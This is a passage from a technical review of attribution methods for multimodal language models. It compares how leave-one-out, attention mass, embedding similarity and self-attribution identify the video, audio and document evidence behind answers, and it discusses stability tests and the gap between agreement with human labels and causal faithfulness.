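Averaging over tokens makes these lifts look smaller than they are. Most tokens in an explanation follow from grammar, the question or what the model has already written, and the fixed text still provides all of that when seconds are hidden. In a response of 60 tokens, a lift of 0.016 per token adds up to 0.96 nats, so the whole response keeps only 38% of the probability it has when random seconds are hidden. One or two words may account for nearly all of that drop. Still, the Qwen2.5-Omni table can't show whether self-attribution or attention works better on video, because their lifts are close (0.013 and 0.016)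 and were measured on different sets of responses.

Small effects also make the test unreliable for individual answers. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the lift of attention mass was positive for 73% of the video questions, so for about one in four, random seconds mattered at least as much. AlHamidi and colleagues found the same limit with their agent. After three reruns with intact frames and three with scrambled ones, 372 of 1,258 questions showed no difference. After seven more reruns of each kind, 180 of these had a positive score and 70 had a negative one.

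Repetition in the input is another reason for small effects, and it occurs in documents as well as video. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 questions from MMDocRAG, the source of the document questions in OmniTrace. In 28% of the usable questions, an excerpt outside the reference labels was enough to establish a required fact. In 52%, at least one fact had two or more supporting excerpts. Claude made the annotations and two people checked a sample.

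They measured the consequences on a separate set of long documents in which the key fact appears more than once. Four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, first answered with everything visible. The researchers then covered the labelled region and, in a separate run, every region containing the same fact. Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the labelled region was covered but not when every such region was. Hiding only the labelled region would have shown that these answers did not depend on that region, but would have missed that they depended on the fact it contained. Hiding also cannot show which copy the model read, since covering one copy leaves another available.

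Repetition also affects ContextCite. When a fact had a copy, the labelled block received about a third of the score it received in documents without copies, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. Repetition should affect leave-one-out even more in the OmniTrace test. Attention mass can select both copies, so that hiding them together shows their full effect. This may be why attention mass reaches 90% of leave-one-out's lift with one excerpt hidden and 100% with three.

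This problem affects systems that act on such tests. Yuan and colleagues discuss EVICT, which covers the region a model cites and withholds the answer if covering the region doesn't change it. They calculate that if Qwen2.5-VL always cited the labelled region, this rule would reject 86% of its correct answers when the fact also appears elsewhere, but only 16% when it doesn't.

### Tests by other groups

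Several independent studies change the input to check what models say about their sources, but none includes embedding similarity. In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) come closest to testing citations in video. They trained small models, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, to reason in steps and cite a time span and a box in the frame for each step. They then blacked out the cited boxes, had the models answer again, and counted how many correct answers became wrong. As a control, they blacked out boxes of the same size elsewhere on the same frames.

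| Blacked out | Cited content | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Cited boxes, CLEVRER | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Cited boxes, NExT-QA | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Cited objects and people on all frames, NExT-QA | 10.2% | 5.5% |

On CLEVRER, which has simple rendered scenes of colliding objects, the model's answers depended on the boxes it cited. On NExT-QA, a collection of real videos to which NExT-GQA later added time labels, hiding the cited boxes had almost the same effect as hiding others. An automatic check of the citations would not have revealed this difference, because most of the cited boxes were on the right object in both collections.

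Repetition across frames explains part of the NExT-QA result. The people and objects the model names are visible on 14 of its 16 frames, but a typical citation covers only two frames. The effect appeared when the researchers blacked them out on every frame. Consistent with this, when a cited box was hidden, the model usually cited another box on the same frame. The small effect of hiding a box therefore does not show that the model ignored that box.

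There are also limits to what a large effect can show. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy trained some models to answer without any reasoning steps, and these depended on the labelled evidence in CLEVRER about as much as the models that cite boxes. The cited boxes do contain what the answer needs, but the model would probably have depended on that content even without citing anything.

*Accuracy Is Not Evidence* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models whose whole answer is a time span, using nearly the same design as OmniTrace. It keeps the correct answer fixed, measures the loss when the frames of the event are blacked out, and subtracts the loss when the same number of frames elsewhere are blacked out. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B the difference was 0.18 to 0.23 nats per token, about ten times the video lifts in OmniTrace. The effect is diluted much less here because the answer contains little more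 than the event's times and the test hides the whole event at once.

Training made the stated times more accurate without making them depend more on the event. Five of the models that the researchers trained or downloaded located 9 to 20 percentage points more events correctly than the original model. In the hiding test, however, they differed from it by no more than 0.09 nats, while two runs of the same training recipe can differ by up to 0.23. Part of the added accuracy came from a greater tendency to give a time span regardless of what the video showed. When every frame was black, the original model still gave a time span for 12% of the questions, and a version fine-tuned on 2,400 examples did so for 78%. The trained models did still use the video. When the researchers moved an event to another part of it, the answers of the three public models followed the event 15 to 21 points more often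 than the original model's did.

Jin and colleagues also trained models to lose confidence when the event disappears. Rewarding only the drop in confidence taught a model to react to any edit, which is the problem that the random control in a lift is meant to detect. When they rewarded the difference from the control, dependence on the event rose by 1.63 nats per token and accuracy still improved by 4.4 points. Evidently, models can be trained to make their stated times depend on the evidence, but training for correct times does not produce that dependence.

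In *Heard But Not Said*, Shin (2026) asked open models to find described moments in music, such as the point where the guitar drops out. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B gave a time span that overlapped the correct one well for 1.1% of the descriptions, and Qwen3-Omni did so for 2.5–4.2%. Always guessing the most common position would have scored 9.8%. Shin then cut each track into two-second pieces and shuffled them. Four models still gave mostly the same answers, so the times in those answers could not have been based on where the sounds were.

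Attention did not reliably locate the right moment in these models. In the two Qwen models, it was somewhat higher on the right moment and followed the sounds to their new places after the shuffle, but a span derived from it was still less accurate than the constant guess. Yes-or-no questions about short excerpts worked better, and on descriptions of which instruments are playing, the models' scores picked out the right moment more often than the constant guess. The result probably exaggerates the weakness of both methods on ordinary recordings, because finding a moment in a whole piece of music is harder than citing a source in a 20-second clip, and the instruments in a song repeat constantly.

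*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) reports a coarser test of ten vision-language models, including current commercial models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model had to name a film's genres from its plot summary and poster, and predict what it would have answered from either one alone. The researchers then gave the models only the summary or only the poster. The models' predictions implied that the summary alone would produce the same genres, and the poster alone would not, for 48.8% of the films. The tests showed this for only 25.5% of the films. The models needed both inputs for 38.0% of the films, but their predictions implied this for only 14.3%.

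Predictions about missing inputs were worse. When given only one of the two inputs, a typical model predicted that adding the other would change its answer for 9.6% of the films, but the answer changed for 70.1%. This counts a change of one genre as a new answer, but under a looser rule the answer still changed for 62.9%. Across all four tasks in the study, the models underestimated how often their answers would change in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. In the other two, no answers changed.

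Self-attribution did better on one of the four tasks, a set of 55 questions about driving scenes. Each question has six camera views split into two groups, with a label for the group that holds the evidence. When a model named a single group as its evidence, it chose the labelled group in 97.3% of cases. When the removal test identified a single group, the model's statement matched that result in only 86.9% of cases. Javadov and colleagues note that a model can name the right cameras even if its answer did not depend on them.

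## Stability tests: what changes with the prompt, the threshold and the segmentation

The first version of OmniTrace describes its explanations as "more stable and interpretable" than those from self-attribution and embedding similarity, but it reports only their agreement with labels, not their stability. By "stable", Yan and colleagues seem to mean mainly that pooling the votes of single tokens over a sentence smooths out noise. They set both models to always pick the most probable token, so every method in the paper, including self-attribution, should return the same sources on a second run.

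### What can vary

An explanation is unstable if its sources change while the output stays the same. The change can come from repeating the query, rewording the prompt, moving the threshold or segmenting the input differently. If the output changes too, a new list of sources may be correct.

Repeating a test gives little evidence about which method is better. Embedding similarity and attention mass are fixed calculations, so they give the same result every time for the same text. ContextCite hides random sets of units, so its scores vary a little from run to run. Self-attribution varies only if the model picks its tokens partly at random, and even then getting the same reply twice is weak evidence that it is right. In *Your VLM Already Knows When*, Huang, Devereux and Wang (2026) found that between 77% and 80% of wrong answers from three video models trained to state times had low entropy,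 meaning that the model put most of its probability on a few tokens. Asking such a model again will usually produce the same wrong time.

A stability test is useful only alongside a test of support or reliance, because a method that always selects the first three seconds of a clip would be perfectly stable.

### What a request for citations does to the response

In the revised version of OmniTrace, Yan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B for inline citations. It gave valid ones in 82% of its responses about documents, 38% of those about audio and 31% of those about video. Of the 120 audio responses that contained a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions. A different example would probably have changed those citations, even with the same recordings.

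Asking for inline citations also changed the answers. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on the video questions fell from 72.3% to 55.3%, a net loss of 51 correct answers out of 300. This is a serious problem for using inline citations to explain a model's normal output, because the model often gives a different response when asked to cite. The effect was much smaller on MiniCPM-o 4.5, which lost 1.3 points of accuracy on the video questions (from 77.0%) and 5.6 points on the audio questions (from 76.3%). Wan and colleagues found no consistent loss across eight models. Requesting attribution after the answer is finished avoids this problem.

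Missing citations are common across audio models. *TAG-Bench* (Dai, Shu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 systems when a described sound or remark occurs in a recording. Eight of them gave no usable time in more than a fifth of their replies, and the worst failed in 69.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Audio Flamingo 2 each failed in only 0.1%, but Audio Flamingo 2 had a mean IoU of 0.5 out of 100, so a model can nearly always give a time and still be inaccurate. Each recording came with a single query, so the benchmark does not show whether a model would give the same time for the same event if the query were worded differently.

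### The same moment in different words

Jung, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ran that test on video in *On the Consistency of Video Large Language Models in Temporal Comprehension*. They started with 707 described moments in clips of household activities, which averaged about 30 seconds, and 1,422 in longer videos. GPT-4o-mini reworded each description three times, by replacing words, switching to the passive or changing the word order. When a model had located the original moment correctly, with an IoU of at least 0.5, the researchers checked whether its answer to the reworded query also had an IoU of at least 0.5 with its first answer.

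They ran two further checks on the same correct answers. In one, they moved the event to another part of the video and asked again. In the other, they asked the model whether the event happened in the time span it had just given, with some questions altered so that the right answer was no. Guessing would score about 50% on this check. These are results for five of the ten models on the short clips:

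| Model | Moment located correctly | Same answer after rewording | Found the moved event | Right about its own span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT | 14.4% | 89.2% | 8.8% | 44.8% |
| VTG-LLM | 26.0% | 62.1% | 32.0% | 23.1% |
| TimeChat | 30.5% | 82.1% | 18.5% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.5% | 74.3% | 32.8% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.6% | 85.7% | 71.7% | 65.8% |

The first column is a share of all the moments, and the others are shares of the correct answers.

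Video-ChatGPT was the most consistent of the ten models when questions were reworded, but among the worst at locating an event after it was moved within the video. Much of its consistency may come from giving similar times whatever the video shows. The time spans that VideoChat2 and Video-LLaVA gave for the original and rearranged videos had an average IoU of about 0.8, although the event's old and new positions overlapped by only 20% on average. These models would have seemed reliable if tested only with reworded questions.

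Gemini 1.5 Flash did well on both checks, so its stability under rewording is more meaningful. Its answers before and after rewording had a mean IoU of 0.76, which corresponds to a shift of about one second between two eight-second spans. The same average could also come from many identical answers and a few completely different ones.

Jung and colleagues report that models perform better when words are replaced than when sentence structure is changed. That holds for most of the open models, but GPT-4o did worst with replaced words on both sets of videos.

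Rewording the instructions can change the results far more than rewording the event description. One version of Video-LLaMA located 15.8% of events with a prompt that only asked when the event happened, but just 0.2% and 0.3% with two prompts that specified an output format. Three other models gave no usable times with at least one of the three prompts. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and current ones follow formatting instructions better, so the result is mainly a reason for caution about comparisons that test self-attribution with a single prompt.

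Ordinary fine-tuning on correct times made TimeChat more consistent across reworded queries but less reliable about its own spans. After this training, it located 55.8% of the moments and gave the same answer to 91.3% of reworded queries, but it was right about its own spans in only 30.0% of cases. Jung and colleagues then added training questions about whether an event happens in a given span, with corrections where it does not. This raised TimeChat's accuracy about its own spans to 58.8% and the share of moments located to 76.2%. The added questions closely resemble the test, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

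There is less evidence for audio. *SpotSound* (2026) describes a model trained to locate short sounds. Its mean IoU was 57.9 with the original queries, 56.3 with synonyms and 54.9 when the queries were rephrased as questions. These small drops are encouraging, but the paper compares each answer with the correct time, not with the model's answers to the other wordings. A model could find different events under each wording and still have nearly the same average.

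Rewording a question can also change the answer to be explained. In *MMAU-Pro* (2025), a benchmark of questions about audio, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on the same recordings rose from 43.4% to 48.2% with one language model's rephrasing of the questions and to 48.6% with another's.

Errors can also be consistent. *Not in Sync* (2025) found that several audio models give times that are about five to seven seconds too early on average, in speech, music and everyday sounds. The typical size of the error was only slightly larger than this average, so most errors must have been in the same direction. One could in principle correct such an error by adding a few seconds to every time these models give, whereas an unstable method would be harder to correct.

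### Changing the question from "when" to "whether"

Some of the instability in the times a model states comes from how the question is asked. Huang and colleagues took unmodified models and replaced the request for times with a series of yes-or-no questions. They showed a model five frames from around one point in the video, asked whether the clip showed the event, and recorded the probability of "yes". After scanning the video this way, they looked more closely around the three points with the highest probabilities and placed a window of fixed length on the best one.

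On Charades-STA, the source of Jung and colleagues' short clips, InternVL2-8B located only 3.76% of events with an IoU of at least 0.5 when it had to write times, but 53.39% when it answered yes-or-no questions. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share rose from 28.41% to 56.77%. A model that fails to state when something happened may therefore still recognize it. This difficulty with times may also explain why so many models could not confirm their own answers in the earlier study, where the question still referred to the span by its start and end times.

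The comparison somewhat favors the yes-or-no method. Its window was eight seconds long because events in the training data lasted 7.8 seconds on average, and the models that had to write times did not have this information. The method also needs token probabilities and 36 questions per event on these clips, so it loses most of the convenience of self-attribution.

### Rewording, encoders and thresholds in embedding similarity

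Embedding similarity stays the same when a run is repeated, but it changes with the wording of the text. *Do Audio-Language Models Understand Linguistic Variations?* (2024) used a language model to paraphrase the captions in several audio search benchmarks and found that audio-text encoders were not robust to the change. Training CLAP on a small set of paraphrases improved search with both the original and the reworded captions, so the weakness comes at least partly from training.

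Vaguer wording also causes problems in video search. *Beyond Caption-Based Queries for Video Moment Retrieval* (2026) found that models that locate moments in videos performed worse with loose search phrases than with detailed captions for the same moments (for example, "food" instead of "green peppers"). These models are more complex than a cosine between two vectors, but a plain encoder also has less to match when a sentence is vague. People's own searches are even vaguer. *CORA* (2026), a paper on audio search, cites a finding that queries on the sound library Freesound average 1.8 tokens. A model's sentences are usually closer to captions, so the paraphrase result is more relevant to attribution.

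The choice of encoder can determine whether embedding similarity scores above or below chance. In the first version of OmniTrace, Yan and colleagues embedded the same Qwen2.5-Omni responses in two ways. On questions about images, vectors from Qwen2.5-Omni's own input stage had an F1 of 36.88 and CLIP vectors had 6.32, compared with 24.70 for random selection. On MiniCPM-o's responses, however, MiniCPM-o's own vectors scored only 5.98. These gaps probably reflect the fixed threshold as much as the quality of the vectors.

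A single threshold works poorly on Huang and colleagues' yes-or-no scores, even with one model and one modality. The median probability of "yes" was 0.202 for clips from inside the event and 0.042 for clips from elsewhere. A threshold of 0.5 found only 26.4% of the clips from inside the event, for an F1 of 0.37. The best threshold, 0.10, raised F1 only to 0.54, because scores run high in some videos and low in others. The highest score in a video was 0.165 at the tenth percentile of videos and 0.906 at the ninetieth. With no threshold, the highest-scoring clip was inside the event in 66.0% of videos.

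Although these scores are not cosines, the same remedy applies to them, which is to rank units or standardize their scores within one recording. Both methods still require choosing how many units to name. None of these studies varied the length of the units that an encoder embeds, so claims about how segment length affects embedding similarity still rest largely on argument.

### Cutting the input differently

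Attention-based methods depend on segmentation as well. Take again an eight-second clip whose seconds have attention masses of 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.08, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The rule in the revised version of OmniTrace, which requires 1.5 times the mean of the other units, selects seconds 4 and 5. That choice is fairly safe from changes in the threshold, since any factor from 1.2 to 2.0 gives the same result. But suppose the units are two seconds long:

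| Unit | Attention mass | Mass needed | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds 1–2 | 0.04 | 0.155 | no |
| Seconds 3–4 | 0.11 | 0.120 | no |
| Seconds 5–6 | 0.15 | 0.100 | yes |
| Seconds 7–8 | 0.05 | 0.150 | no |

The method now selects seconds 5 and 6, although the model's attention is the same. Second 4 drops out because its neighbour received little attention. The two selections share one second out of three, so their IoU is 0.33. If seconds 4 to 6 are the correct sources, both selections have an F1 of 0.80, so comparing them with labels would not reveal the change.

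When Yan and colleagues merged units in real videos, the new selections overlapped the original ones by 0.60 and 0.50 in two tests, where 1 would mean no change. Some loss is unavoidable, because selecting a longer unit also selects neighbouring seconds. Two random selections of a fifth of a video would share only about a fifth of their seconds, so attention mass still identifies roughly the same places, but it does not support claiming that one particular second is the source. In meeting recordings, agreement with labels also depended heavily on the speech segments used.

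The length of the units limits the score of any method, however good its ranking. Huang and colleagues give the formula for their fixed window. If a window of length $W$ is centred perfectly on an event of length $g$, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\min(W, g)}{\max(W, g)}$$

An eight-second window cannot have an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.375 with a three-second event. On ActivityNet Captions, where the window was 80 seconds, events shorter than 40 seconds or longer than 160 could never count as located at an IoU of 0.5. For some of these lengths, the highest point of the scan still fell inside the event up to 95% of the time, so answers that scored zero would still have helped someone who only wanted to know where to start playing the video.

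### Changing the signal or the model

The first version of OmniTrace describes its results as robust across several underlying signals. This is roughly true for Qwen2.5-Omni on text and meetings. On images in illustrated conversations, however, F1 for the same responses was 76.59 with attention from all layers, 51.82 with attention from the last layer and 42.24 with gradients. In the comparisons with labels, the best signal also differed between Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o.

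Tracing by votes is the clearest case of a method that does not transfer between models. Its audio lift was 86% below that of attention mass on MiniCPM-o but level with it on Qwen3-Omni. The method therefore failed on only one of the three models, but nobody could have predicted which one from the results on Qwen2.5-Omni.

Attention can also change when it should not. *Unleashing the Potential of Multimodal LLMs for Zero-Shot Spatio-Temporal Video Grounding* (2025) compared a model's attention maps for video frames in their original and reversed order, using descriptions of a person's fixed attributes, such as clothing. A red coat is in the same place in a frame whichever way the video runs, yet the attention maps often differed. The model tended to locate the person least accurately in the videos where the maps differed most. This check needs no labels and only one extra run, so users of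 attention-based methods could use it to identify individual results they should not trust.

### Whether people can use the sources

No published user study seems to have tested whether sources from any of these methods help people check an answer about a recording or video. Yan and colleagues hired experts for the first version of OmniTrace, but only to check the labels. The paper's description of its explanations as interpretable is based on their form, which links whole sentences to short lists of passages, images or time spans. Self-attribution and embedding similarity can produce lists in the same form, so there is no evidence that people find their sources harder to interpret.

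In a suitable experiment, researchers would plant errors in summaries of recordings, give people sources chosen by different methods or no sources, and measure how many errors people find and how long they take. Some sources should be wrong but plausible, since a citation might make people less likely to check.

The results could differ from the rankings in this literature. For a two-second event, a model's timestamp scores zero whether it is five seconds early or five seconds late. But a listener who starts playback at the early timestamp will soon hear the event, while one who starts at the late timestamp will miss it.

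## Why agreement with labels and causal tests disagree

In the revised version of OmniTrace, Yan and colleagues scored the same rankings of inputs by lift and by agreement with evidence that people marked. The two scores put the methods in different orders.

### Rankings scored against marked evidence

For the video questions, annotators had marked the seconds that contain the answer. For the document questions, the dataset lists the passages and images that the answer needs. The table gives results on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, including how often a method's top-ranked unit was a marked one:

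| Ranking | Video, AUROC | Video, top unit marked | Documents, AUROC | Documents, top unit marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.500 | 21.5% | 0.500 | 19.4% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.604 | 28.8% | 0.763 | 52.7% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.549 | 30.9% | 0.721 | 65.7% |
| ContextCite | 0.566 | 34.2% | 0.743 | 64.2% |
| Attention mass | 0.637 | 23.0% | 0.829 | 69.8% |
| Attention mass, trained heads | 0.626 | 32.1% | 0.815 | 69.5% |

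Embedding similarity has a higher AUROC than leave-one-out on both video and documents, but leave-one-out's top units have 1.7 to 2 times the lift. Leave-one-out does better when only the top unit counts, especially on documents.

Attention mass has the best AUROC in both cases, but the single second of video it ranks highest is a marked one only 23.0% of the time, barely more often than chance. Embedding similarity's top-ranked second is a marked one 28.8% of the time. This is weak evidence for embeddings, because the gap is roughly 15 questions and the paper gives no interval for it. Still, the results suggest that default attention mass is unlikely to be much help to someone who wants one second to replay.

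The two measures can disagree on the boiling-water clip, where seconds 4 to 6 show the thermometer. Leave-one-out might give a high score to second 5, the sharpest view, and zero to every other second, because the reading is still visible when any one of them is hidden. Its top second would be correct, but seconds 4 and 6 would only tie with the five irrelevant seconds, so its AUROC would be 10/15, or 0.67. If attention mass ranked second 3 first, followed by seconds 4, 5 and 6, its AUROC would be higher, at 12/15, or 0.80, despite the wrong top second, because each thermometer second would outrank four of the five irrelevant ones.

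Attention could score high on documents partly because images are overrepresented in both its top choices and the labels. Images are about a third of the excerpts but 67% of the marked evidence. They make up 59% of attention's top choices and 48% of leave-one-out's. This effect is probably small, because images make up only 52% of the trained heads' choices, and those heads have almost the same AUROC as attention.

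Self-attribution returns a list, so Yan and colleagues scored it by F1. Qwen2.5-Omni's citations scored 0.22 on documents and 0.10 on video, while the units selected by attention mass scored 0.48 and 0.20. About a fifth of the units are marked, so citing every unit would score roughly 0.33, which is higher than either method's score on video.

### Hiding what people marked

The researchers also hid the marked units and compared the effect with that of hiding the same number of random units. The table compares the resulting lifts with those of attention mass. The audio questions have no marked evidence.

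| Model | Video, marked | Video, attention | Documents, marked | Documents, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.211 | 0.348 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.027 | 0.334 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.027 | 0.033 | 0.267 | 0.316 |

On Qwen2.5-Omni's documents, the excerpts people marked mattered less than the two ranked highest by attention, even though people marked nearly three per question on average. On MiniCPM-o, the marked excerpts mattered about three times as much as the two ranked highest by attention. This doesn't mean that MiniCPM-o uses documents the way an annotator would, because default attention mass is computed from the wrong layers of that model, and the two excerpts ranked highest by leave-one-out mattered more than the marked ones.

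Marked evidence is a fair but incomplete guide to what a model relies on. Hiding it always did more damage on average than hiding random units, but how much it misses varies from model to model.

### Where the two measures part

Repeated evidence is one reason. If a manual gives the warranty period on pages 3 and 9, an annotator will mark both pages. Leave-one-out may score both near zero, because hiding one page leaves the answer available on the other. Embedding similarity ranks both near the top, matching the labels. In this case the labels reflect what the model needs more closely than leave-one-out does.

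General knowledge affects the scores in the same way, but for a different reason. Zhang and colleagues collected a question that asks where a person is pouring cooking oil. The other options include the sink, the floor and the counter, so a model can choose "into the wok" without using the video. An annotator would mark the seconds of pouring, but hiding them might not change the model's answer. If so, the hiding test correctly shows that the model didn't need them. Such cases may become more common in multiple-choice tests as models improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.2% on VideoMME without the videos, up from 53.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

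A model may also use a cue that no annotator would think of marking. Suppose a model is given a cooking video and outputs, "The man is a professional chef." An annotator marks the seconds in which he chops an onion very fast, but the model relies on a television channel's logo in the first two seconds, because most people shown on that channel in its training data were chefs. Hiding the first two seconds would reveal this. If an attribution method identified the logo, a comparison with the annotator's labels would count that as an error.

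The labels are also unreliable when the model is wrong, because they mark the evidence for the correct answer. On document questions that Qwen2.5-Omni answered correctly, the excerpt ranked highest by attention was a labeled one in 90% of cases. The overall figure of 69.8% implies a rate of roughly 63% for the other answers. Some of the additional misses may correctly identify the excerpts that led the model to a wrong answer.

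Finally, labels follow conventions. For the video questions, annotators were instructed to mark only the answer if it was separated in time from the event the question mentions. If a question asks what a girl did after dropping a ball and she picks it up 20 seconds later, annotators leave the drop unmarked, although a model needs it to find the right moment.

Such choices can substantially change how models rank. Jin and colleagues compared two sets of human labels for 870 questions about locating events in videos, and the rankings of nine model configurations under the two sets had a correlation of only 0.15. Much of the difference came from the length of the marked spans. One model's score under the original labels rose from 41.7% to 67.8% when they set each of its spans to eight seconds and kept the same centre.

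### Right answers without the marked moment

OmniTrace's video questions come from NExT-GQA, which *Can I Trust Your Answer?* (2023) introduced to test whether models that answer correctly have looked at the relevant moment. Its test videos average about 40 seconds, and the spans marked as relevant average about 7. FrozenBiLM, the best model at answering, got 69.1% of the questions right, but it both answered correctly and located the moment for only 15.8%. A moment counted as located if at least half of the model's span lay inside a marked one. People answered 93.3% of the questions correctly, and both answered correctly and located the moment for 82.1%.

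Both of the model's figures are shares of all questions, so it located the moment for about 23% of its correct answers. The paper's introduction gives this share as 16%, which doesn't match the paper's own definition.

The researchers built these spans from FrozenBiLM's attention, starting with the frame that had the most and extending the span to nearby frames with high attention. The spans met the overlap rule for 22.1% of the questions, about as often as a single random frame would. The model was also almost as accurate when its attention missed the relevant moment as when it hit (68% and 71%, calculated from the published figures). The 15.8% is therefore better evidence that attention was a poor guide to which frames this model used than that the model did not use the relevant frames.

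In a second, more direct experiment, accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.2% when the model received frames only from outside the marked moment. With frames only from inside it, accuracy was 68.5%, and a version trained without any video reached 56.7%. Video therefore added about 12 points, but which part the model saw hardly mattered. The researchers suspect that the image vectors were too coarse to tell one frame from another. They also found that models can easily answer when something in the answer, such as grass or snow, is visible throughout the video, so the marked seconds were enough to justify such answers but not necessary for them.

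Later systems point to the marked moment more often. In *DiffGround*, Lee, Salimi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer questions from eight evenly spaced frames and to list the numbers of the frames that served as evidence. It answered 77.9% of the questions correctly, and gave both a correct answer and a correct location for 30.5%. *Chain-of-Glimpse* (2026) reports 32.1% for a 7B model. These systems state or search for their evidence, so the rise since 2023 reflects a change of method as well as better models.

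Embedding similarity improved GPT-4o's self-attribution in the same study. When Lee and colleagues gave it the eight frames most similar to the question, the share of answers that were both right and located rose to 37.3%, with almost no change in accuracy. Adding a predicted description of the action to the search raised the share to 38.5%. But this measure favours short spans, and mean IoU fell from 25.5 to 20.0 when the search used only the question. The full method extended the chosen frames to whole actions, which restored the IoU but lowered the share of right and located answers to 35.0%.

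Smaller models did worse in this pipeline. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 74.8% of the questions correctly, but it both answered correctly and located the supporting evidence for only 23.7%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B often gave default frame numbers such as "1, 2" regardless of what the video showed.

The gap also appears with still images. In *Benchmarking Answer-Grounding Consistency in Remote Sensing Visual Question Answering* (2026), InternVL3-8B answered 76.92% of questions about images correctly, but the regions it marked supported its answer in 50.78% of cases.

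Whether a model needs the marked moment also depends on the task. When Jin and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to say when an event happens, its accuracy was 69% lower with the marked frames blacked out than with the same number of other frames blacked out. That task has no answer options to exploit, and the rest of the video seldom shows when the event happens.

### Scrambled frames and marked intervals

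AlHamidi and colleagues compared sensitivity with labels for each question. They scrambled every frame their agent had retrieved, using a filter that keeps each frame's overall balance of coarse and fine patterns but destroys most of its recognizable content. A question's sensitivity score is the share of reruns with scrambled frames in which the answer changed, minus the same share for reruns with intact frames.

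The videos come from LVBench, a benchmark that marks the interval containing each answer. The agent had retrieved something from that interval for 520 of 1,249 questions. If sensitivity tracked marked evidence, those questions should have had higher scores. The AUROC for telling them from the others was 0.532, with a 95% interval of 0.499 to 0.566, so the score was close to useless for this purpose. The averages show why:

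| Agent's answer | Frames from the marked interval | No such frames |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.453 (275 questions) | 0.325 (293 questions) |
| Wrong | 0.191 (245 questions) | 0.242 (436 questions) |

More than half of the agent's correct answers came without any frame from the interval the annotators had marked, yet scrambling the frames still changed many of these answers. The agent evidently depended on unmarked frames, some of which may have been good evidence. Among wrong answers the pattern reversed, and scrambling changed the agent's answers more often when it had missed the interval.

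Yan and colleagues cite this result as evidence that sensitivity to removing frames is only weakly related to annotated evidence. That is fair for this agent, although the experiment scrambled frames rather than removing them. The comparison also differs from the one in OmniTrace, which ranks the seconds within one video. AlHamidi and colleagues compute one score for all retrieved frames together, so it cannot show which frame mattered. An agent that relies entirely on frames outside the marked interval should still score high, so even a perfect measure of reliance could have a low AUROC here. The score is also noisy because there were only three reruns per condition, and this noise pulls the AUROC towards 0.5.

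### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, with its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may accept a prediction that the model made for some other reason. They say this could be the worst case, because an obviously bad explanation would at least make the judge suspicious.

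They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human labels. People don't know how the model reached its output, so they can only mark the evidence it should have used. Labels also fail for wrong answers, which need explaining as much as right ones. By this standard, the AUROC figures computed against human-marked evidence measure plausibility.

"Plausible" is slightly too weak a term for the marked seconds of video, because a marked second has to show the answer, not just look convincing. A thermometer that reads 95 °C may pass at a glance as evidence for "The water boils at 100 °C", but it does not support the sentence.

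An explanation can be useful without being faithful to how the model produced its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the explanations that looked better and make better decisions, even though every explanation was false. Similarly, an experiment showing that cited sources help people find errors in a summary would not show whether the model had used those sources.

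Researchers instead test faithfulness by relying on assumptions, and the paper identifies three. One is that models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a faithful method should explain them similarly. Another is that similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations. Embedding similarity does well on tests of both without using the model, so passing these tests doesn't establish that a method is faithful, although failing them can show that it isn't.

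Tests that hide inputs rely on the remaining assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this assumption, and the example with the warranty period on two pages violates it, so lift is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness. Because almost any method has a counterexample, Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. The MiniCPM-o results support this advice, since default attention mass is a reasonable guide to that model's use of audio but a poor guide to its use of documents.

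### Choosing a criterion

Someone checking a claim needs evidence that supports it, whether or not the model used that evidence. Evidence against the claim is at least as valuable, so a method that returns a contradicting thermometer reading of 95 °C has succeeded, even though the correct answer in many label sets would be an empty list.

Embedding similarity works fairly well for shortlisting evidence, since it also finds material that contradicts the claim. The document excerpt it ranked highest was marked as evidence in about half of the OmniTrace questions, which is not good enough for a single citation. The quality of self-attribution depends heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-Omni's citations agreed poorly with the marked evidence. Qwen3-Omni's reached an F1 of 0.39 on the document questions it answered correctly, below attention mass's 0.61. Larger models do much better in citation benchmarks.

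Debugging requires knowing which inputs the model relied on. If a model called an amateur a professional chef because of a channel logo, an engineer has to find the logo to explain the error, but judging methods by their agreement with labels would favour those that miss it. Embedding similarity would probably miss the logo because it has little to do with the model's sentence. Self-attribution would tend to miss it too if the prompt asks for supporting evidence, because the amateur's chopping is a better justification.

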